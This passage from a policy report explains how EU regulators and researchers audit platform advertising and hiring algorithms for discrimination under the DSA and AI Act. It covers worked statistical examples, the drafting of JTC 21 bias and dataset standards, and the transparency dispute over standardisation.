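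Of these examples, the YouTube moderation study is closest to a discrimination audit, because Article 21 of the Charter also prohibits discrimination based on political opinion. The designs can build on one another. A complaint may reveal a possible harm, reverse engineering may show which inputs matter, and a risk-measuring study can then estimate the size of the harm.

### Planning an audit of job advertisements

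Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a platform shows job advertisements less often to women. The risk is already known. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, cite a 2019 study by Muhammad Ali and colleagues on how Facebook's delivery of advertisements can lead to biased outcomes. The next step is therefore a risk-measuring study. Applied to this question, the steps in the JRC review might look like this:

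| Step | Choice |
|---|---|
| Scope | The system that decides who sees paid job advertisements on one platform in one country |
| Hypothesis | When an employer opens an advertisement to all adults, women are less likely to see it |
| Outcome | The share of eligible women who see it, divided by the share of eligible men |
| Treatment | The sex recorded in the user's profile |
| Confounders | Age, region, time spent on the platform, and the timing and budget of the campaign |
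| Baseline | A museum advertisement with the same audience, budget and dates |
| Data source | Delivery counts from the platform, checked against advertisements the auditor buys |

In an invented example, the platform shows the job advertisement to 6,000 of 100,000 eligible women and 9,000 of 100,000 eligible men, a ratio of 0.67. The museum advertisement reaches 9,500 women and 10,000 men, a ratio of 0.95. Women are therefore slightly harder to reach in general, perhaps because other advertisers are paying more for their attention, but this explains only a small part of the gap. The auditor should report both ratios, because fewer women saw the job advertisement, whatever the reason.

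Choosing the confounders is the hardest part. Time spent on the platform affects how many advertisements anyone can see, so it makes sense to compare women and men who are equally active. But if the platform shows the job mainly to people "interested in engineering" and assigns that label mostly to men, adjusting for inferred interests would remove the effect the auditor is looking for. The auditor could calculate the gap with and without that adjustment to see how much of it comes from the label.

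Each source of data also has a weakness:

- The public repositories of advertisements required by Article 39 show what ran, but the auditor also needs to know who could have seen an advertisement and did not.
- Fake accounts that differ only in their stated sex isolate its effect well, but they lack a real person's history and may break the platform's terms.
- Volunteers can donate their own data, but they may be unlike other users.
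- Buying advertisements tests delivery to real people, who then see the auditor's material.

The best source would be the platform's own counts by sex, age, region and activity. Article 40 of the DSA lets vetted researchers request non-public data to study systemic risks, and a separate provision of the article gives researchers access to publicly available data. The Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025. Requests go through a dedicated portal, and Pierri and colleagues expected the first decisions in late February 2026. They warned that the process would probably be slow, especially for the first requests, because researchers, regulators, data protection officers and platforms are likely to differ in language and expectations. Researchers also often need data to win funding and funding to apply for data.

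### What is public about enforcement

In *Auditing the Algorithms* (2025), a European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency news article about a review of algorithm audits, the JRC names discrimination among the risks that platform algorithms can contribute to. The review uses only published audits, so it does not show which audit designs ECAT's inspectors use or whether they have ever measured an exposure gap.

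ECAT's recent calls for research give only a rough idea of its priorities. Its *ECAT Research Workshop 2026* (2026) invited work on any systemic risk, with priority for generative AI and for studies using the DSA's transparency tools. The call's examples include addiction, harmful content and effects on vulnerable groups, but not discrimination.

Sekwenz and colleagues report that X received a €120 million fine under the DSA for misleading "verified" labels and for shortcomings in its advertising repository and researcher data access. The fine was not for discrimination, but an auditor would need both the repository and the data access for the job advertisement study. Sekwenz and colleagues also say that the DSA still lacks case law, which leaves auditors with little guidance on what would count as proof of discrimination.

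### When limited data gives the wrong answer

An audit with poor data can find bias against the wrong group. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models built on US records, one predicting reoffending and the other public health insurance. In one example, the model's selection rates differed by 7 percentage points between black and white people. More than 10 per cent of samples of 1,000 people, and 25 per cent of samples of 500, showed bias against the wrong group.

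The job advertisement audit would have the same problem. With 100,000 women and 100,000 men, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the ratio of 0.67 runs from about 0.65 to 0.69. With 200 women and 200 men and the same rates, it runs from about 0.33 to 1.35, so the auditor could not tell which sex was less likely to see the advertisement.

Auditors could get more access without receiving everyone's personal records. Zaccour and colleagues found that group totals stayed mostly reliable after they added random noise to protect privacy. This worked even under strong protection with more than 5,000 people, but 1,000 people required a weaker setting. They tested yes-or-no classifiers, so the result may not apply directly to rankings, but the proposed audit also needs only counts of people who did and did not see an advertisement.

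Totals require trust in whoever produces them. Pierri and colleagues describe research with Meta that did not disclose temporary changes to the algorithm around the 2020 US election. This omission made Meta's platforms look better at limiting misinformation than they normally were. An auditor could repeat the test over several months and ask for a record of changes to the algorithm. Compliance auditors also have an advantage over outside researchers, because platforms must give them meaningful access to internal systems and testing environments.

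### From equal exposure to equal opportunity

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, raised a broader objection in a 2022 lecture, *The Limits of the Quantitative Approach to Discrimination*. He argued that statistical methods, as researchers currently use them, mostly help justify the status quo. Researchers who start by assuming there is no discrimination put the burden of proof on the people affected, and data from a single moment miss disadvantages that build up over time.

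The job advertisement audit is open to this criticism. Women who saw fewer engineering jobs last year had fewer chances to click on one, so the platform may now have data suggesting that they are less interested. Even equal exposure would not show that women and men get the same jobs or pay.

Simple statistics can still help people challenge a system. Zaccour and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compared groups using only the total numbers of right and wrong predictions made by the fraud detection system. The analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. For job advertisements, an auditor could repeat the measurements over time, interview users and follow people from seeing an advertisement to applying and being hired. Following them as far as hiring would require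 employers' records, which a request for platform data under Article 40 would not provide.

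## Writing fairness into European standards

A DSA audit can follow a job advertisement only within the platform's data. The AI Act covers the software an employer uses to rank applicants, and treats recruitment as a high-risk use. It requires the providers of such systems (the companies that develop them) to look for bias in their data, but leaves the method to European technical standards. Following these standards will not show that a platform complies with the DSA, which ECAT helps to enforce.

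### From legal duty to technical standard

Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies. For AI, these are the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, which set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission explained the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The main steps are:

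| Step | Who decides | The JRC's part |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular legal requirements | Research and workshops on what standards should cover |
| Drafting | Experts appointed by national standards bodies write the text in JTC 21 | Monitoring the work and commenting on drafts |
| Enquiry and vote | Anyone can comment, and the national bodies vote | No vote |
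| Assessment | The Commission checks the standard against the law and its own request | Technical support |
| Citation | The Commission publishes the reference in the Official Journal | No say in the decision |

Citation creates a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

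The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was final, and replaced that request in 2025. One item, quoted by BSI (the British standards body), concerns the "governance and quality of data sets used to build AI systems".

In February 2025, about a dozen officials from DG CONNECT and the JRC reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. Their checklist, which the Commission will also use for the final assessment, covers whether tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices.

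The JRC can therefore point out that a draft lacks a usable test for bias, but it can't choose the test. Even the Commission says it is "not empowered to interfere" in the technical content as long as a standard meets the legal requirements. Its only sanction is to refuse to cite the standard. It could then write its own "common specifications", although it had no plans to when it replied to the Ombudsman.

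### The 2022 workshop

The JRC had more freedom to make proposals before drafting began. On 8 and 9 June 2022 it held an online workshop with CEN and CENELEC on data quality for AI. The programme, CEN-CENELEC's *Workshop on Data quality requirements for inclusive, non-biased and trustworthy AI* (2022), lists Isabelle Hupont, Josep Soler Garrido and Songül Tolan on the management team and Emilia Gómez on the advisory board.

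More than 178 people from 36 countries took part in the workshop, according to the report by Balahur, Jenet and colleagues (2022), *Data quality requirements for inclusive, non-biased and trustworthy AI*. Companies made up 36 per cent of the participating organisations, the public sector just under a quarter, and standards bodies and universities slightly under a fifth each. Civil society accounted for only 4 per cent.

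The panel on documenting datasets heard that data scientists spend about 60 per cent of their time preparing data and another 19 per cent collecting it. Much of this work is manual and prone to error, and developers often can't trace the origin of material taken from the web. Voluntary templates already existed, such as "Datasheets for Datasets", a questionnaire about how a dataset was made and what it contains. The panel gave priority to four additions:

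- a standard checklist for dataset quality;
- a method for tracing where data came from and what happened to them;
- a common vocabulary and labelling scheme;
- software for documenting, cleaning and measuring data.

The panel thought the checklist and the tracing method would take relatively little effort. It expected the other two to be harder because the field had no consensus and the types of data varied widely.

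The panel on bias, which included David Reichel of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, had less existing work to build on. It called for an agreed definition of fairness, measures with broad support, benchmark datasets for bias tests, and research on detecting hidden discrimination. It did not choose between the competing fairness tests. Speakers at a session on education and employment added that "bias" and "discrimination" mean different things to engineers and lawyers. They also wanted explanations for individual workers and a ban on assessing their performance by AI alone. A technical committee could standardise the vocabulary, but a ban would need legislation.

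The clearest result of the workshop is a section in CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), a technical report drafted by JTC 21. The section has the workshop's title and appears under the heading "JRC research and data-related standards on AI". The report is an overview, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. JTC 21's drafts on datasets and bias cover many of the workshop's topics, but Article 10 of the AI Act covers them too, so the overlap alone does not show that the workshop influenced the drafts.

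### Why international standards are not enough

Balahur and colleagues also considered which international standards Europe could adopt. They thought Europe could take most of its terminology from ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, but expected it to need its own work on concrete measures of data quality, risk management and methods for assessing high-risk systems.

The Commission later judged ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement, partly because "risk" means something different in each. ISO management standards relate risk to an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects disabled applicants might pose a serious risk to them even if it poses little risk to the company's objectives.

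There is also an international specification, TS 12791 (ISO/IEC, 2024), on reducing unwanted bias in classification and regression models at each stage from design to disposal. It is "context-agnostic", so a provider still has to work out which groups and harms matter in hiring. *Standardised bias?*, a critical article on the role of the standards bodies, points out that the European version is also a technical specification, not a standard.

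### What the AI Act requires on bias

Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The text is set out in Davenport (2025), *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, a presentation by James Davenport of the University of Bath, who convenes the JTC 21 working group on data and bias. Providers must:

- manage and account for their design choices, the origin and preparation of the data, and their assumptions about what the data measure;
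- examine the data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination;
- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases;
- identify gaps in the data and ways to address them;
- use data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

The article emphasizes feedback, where a system's outputs become its later inputs, as could happen if a hiring tool learned from shortlists it had helped to produce. The article sets no minimum sample size or maximum gap between groups.

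In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed its duties for high-risk systems, partly because standards were delayed. The duties had been due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The amendment also widened the permission to use sensitive data, previously in Article 10(5) and now in a new Article 4a. "Special categories" of personal data include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex, age or nationality. A provider of a high-risk system may process them where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

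- no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work;
- technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example through pseudonyms;
- only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- the provider's records explain why the processing was necessary.

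Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. They must meet the same conditions, and the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The extension does not oblige anyone to test for bias. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities had asked for strict necessity, a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

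### The draft standards on bias and datasets

Two drafts from Davenport's group deal with these duties. DIN, the German standards institute, lists the bias standard as prEN 18283 in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with an English draft dated November 2026, which suggests the public enquiry has begun or is close. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* entry on dataset quality and governance lists the dataset standard under the planned number prEN 18284.

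| | prEN 18283 | prEN 18284 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of DIN project | November 2024 | September 2024 |
| Scope | Bias from data and from the design of the algorithm | Creating and managing datasets |
| Main content | Concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias | Measures of representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness |

Davenport outlined both drafts in June 2025, though they may have changed since. The bias standard had chapters on managing and assessing bias, reducing it in raw data and annotations, and limiting its effects. The dataset standard covered data from planning through collection and labelling to release, maintenance and retirement. Davenport had written "help welcomed" next to "Measures of bias", and the group was still looking for the agreed measures that the workshop had asked for three years earlier.

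According to DIN, the bias standard also covers bias that is unwanted under the specifications of the provider and the organisation using the system. This gives companies considerable influence over what counts as a problem. However, the standard cannot override Article 10, which requires them to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not their specifications mention them.

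The group was not trying to standardise the rule on sensitive data. Davenport explained that the rule was a conditional permission, not a requirement, and that the committee lacked the expertise to turn phrases such as "strictly necessary" into a technical test.

### What a hiring system's provider would document

Suppose a company sells software that recommends applicants for interview. It trained the system on 40,000 old applications, using recruiters' past decisions as the outcome to predict. Its records under Article 10 might look like this:

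| Subject | What the provider records |
|---|---|
| Origin | Which employers supplied the applications, when, and why they first collected them |
| Meaning of the outcome | "Shortlisted" means a recruiter chose the person, which may differ from being able to do the job |
| Preparation | How staff removed duplicates and coded career breaks and foreign qualifications |
| Representativeness | How the applicants compare by sex, age, region and occupation with those the system will assess |
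| Possible bias | Results by group, and inputs such as career breaks that may stand in for sex |
| Mitigation | What the provider changed, with results before and after |
| Gaps | Groups with too few people, and plans to collect more data |

Suppose the provider then tests the system on 2,000 other applicants:

| Group | Recommended | Selection ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 160 of 800 women (20%); 300 of 1,200 men (25%) | 0.80 | 0.68–0.95 |
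| Over 55, compared with others | 9 of 60 over 55 (15%); 451 of 1,940 others (23%) | 0.65 | 0.35–1.18 |

The gap between women and men is unlikely to be due to chance, so the provider should look for its cause. The result for older applicants is too uncertain to show whether there is a gap, so the provider should record it as a shortage of data.

The provider also has to justify its choice of fairness measure, because different measures can give conflicting results. Comparing error rates would mean assuming that the recruiters' past decisions were correct. Comparing selection rates avoids this assumption but ignores differences in qualifications. Reporting both, broken down by type of job, would be sensible, since the Barcelona audit found gaps in full-time work that were not visible in the overall hiring figures.

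A provider must rely on Article 4a to test by ethnic origin, but can test by sex and age under ordinary data protection law. For ethnic origin, the provider would have to explain why synthetic data were not enough and keep the information away from everyone else. That seems to prevent an outside auditor from receiving the individual records, so the provider might have to run the auditor's tests itself. The deletion rule also makes it harder to repeat a test later, which is a reason to keep anonymous group totals.

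These records would not cover everything that happens after the sale. An employer might add a filter that excludes many older applicants, or recruiters might follow the recommendations selectively, so someone would still have to test the final decisions.

### Should standards bodies decide what is fair?

In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how these standards are made. In the letter opening the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman asks the Commission to account for its part in the process.

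The EU Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in its 2016 James Elliott judgment, so the group argues that their drafting should also be open and accountable. It says large technology companies dominate the work, and wants JTC 21 to publish its minutes, its working documents and the affiliations of its experts. It would also require consultants to name their clients.

In work on bias, the choice between equal selection rates and equal error rates affects who gets a job, and engineering expertise cannot settle which is fairer. People outside the process also cannot easily see who made the choice. The committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation, and the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says all ongoing projects are confidential. The Commission told the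 group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

The Commission's best argument is that legislators set the rights and standards bodies only work out how to implement them. That work takes technical knowledge, much of which companies have, and companies will also be the main users of the standards. Without a common method, each provider could choose the test that made its product look best.

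The Commission adds that organisations for small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers take part with EU funding, as does Equinet, the network of equality bodies. It acknowledges that the cost and length of the process make it hard for these organisations to contribute. It also cites a JTC 21 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey doesn't settle how much influence industry has, because an "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients, and membership doesn't show who writes the text.

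The Commission accepts that the public has a right to see harmonised standards once they are part of EU law, as the Court ruled in 2024. It argues that this right does not cover drafts, because they have no legal effect until they are cited. Even if that is correct, the committee will have made its main choices before citation. The public enquiry comes earlier, but commenters see a proposed text without knowing who argued for it. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

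The two sides disagree less on substance than they seem to. A standard can reasonably specify how to calculate a selection ratio, how to report its uncertainty and what to record. Courts decide under equality law whether an employer can justify a ratio of 0.80, and a standard that set a safe threshold would go beyond measurement.

### Links with ECAT

Several people have been involved in both the standards work and ECAT. Soler Garrido, Gómez and Hupont contributed to both the 2022 workshop and ECAT's 2024 publication, and Soler Garrido also analysed AI standards for the JRC in 2023 and 2024.

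They also share some methods, including comparing results between groups, tracing where data came from and monitoring systems after launch. The workshop had a session on social media, content moderation and recommender systems, although the AI Act does not class these as high-risk. These overlaps do not show that ECAT uses the draft standards in DSA investigations.

The 2026 amendment legally links the AI Act to the Digital Services Act (DSA) by giving the Commission supervisory powers under the AI Act over AI systems that are part of very large platforms or search engines. The European Parliament and Council say the assessment should start from the risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits the DSA already requires. Officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.
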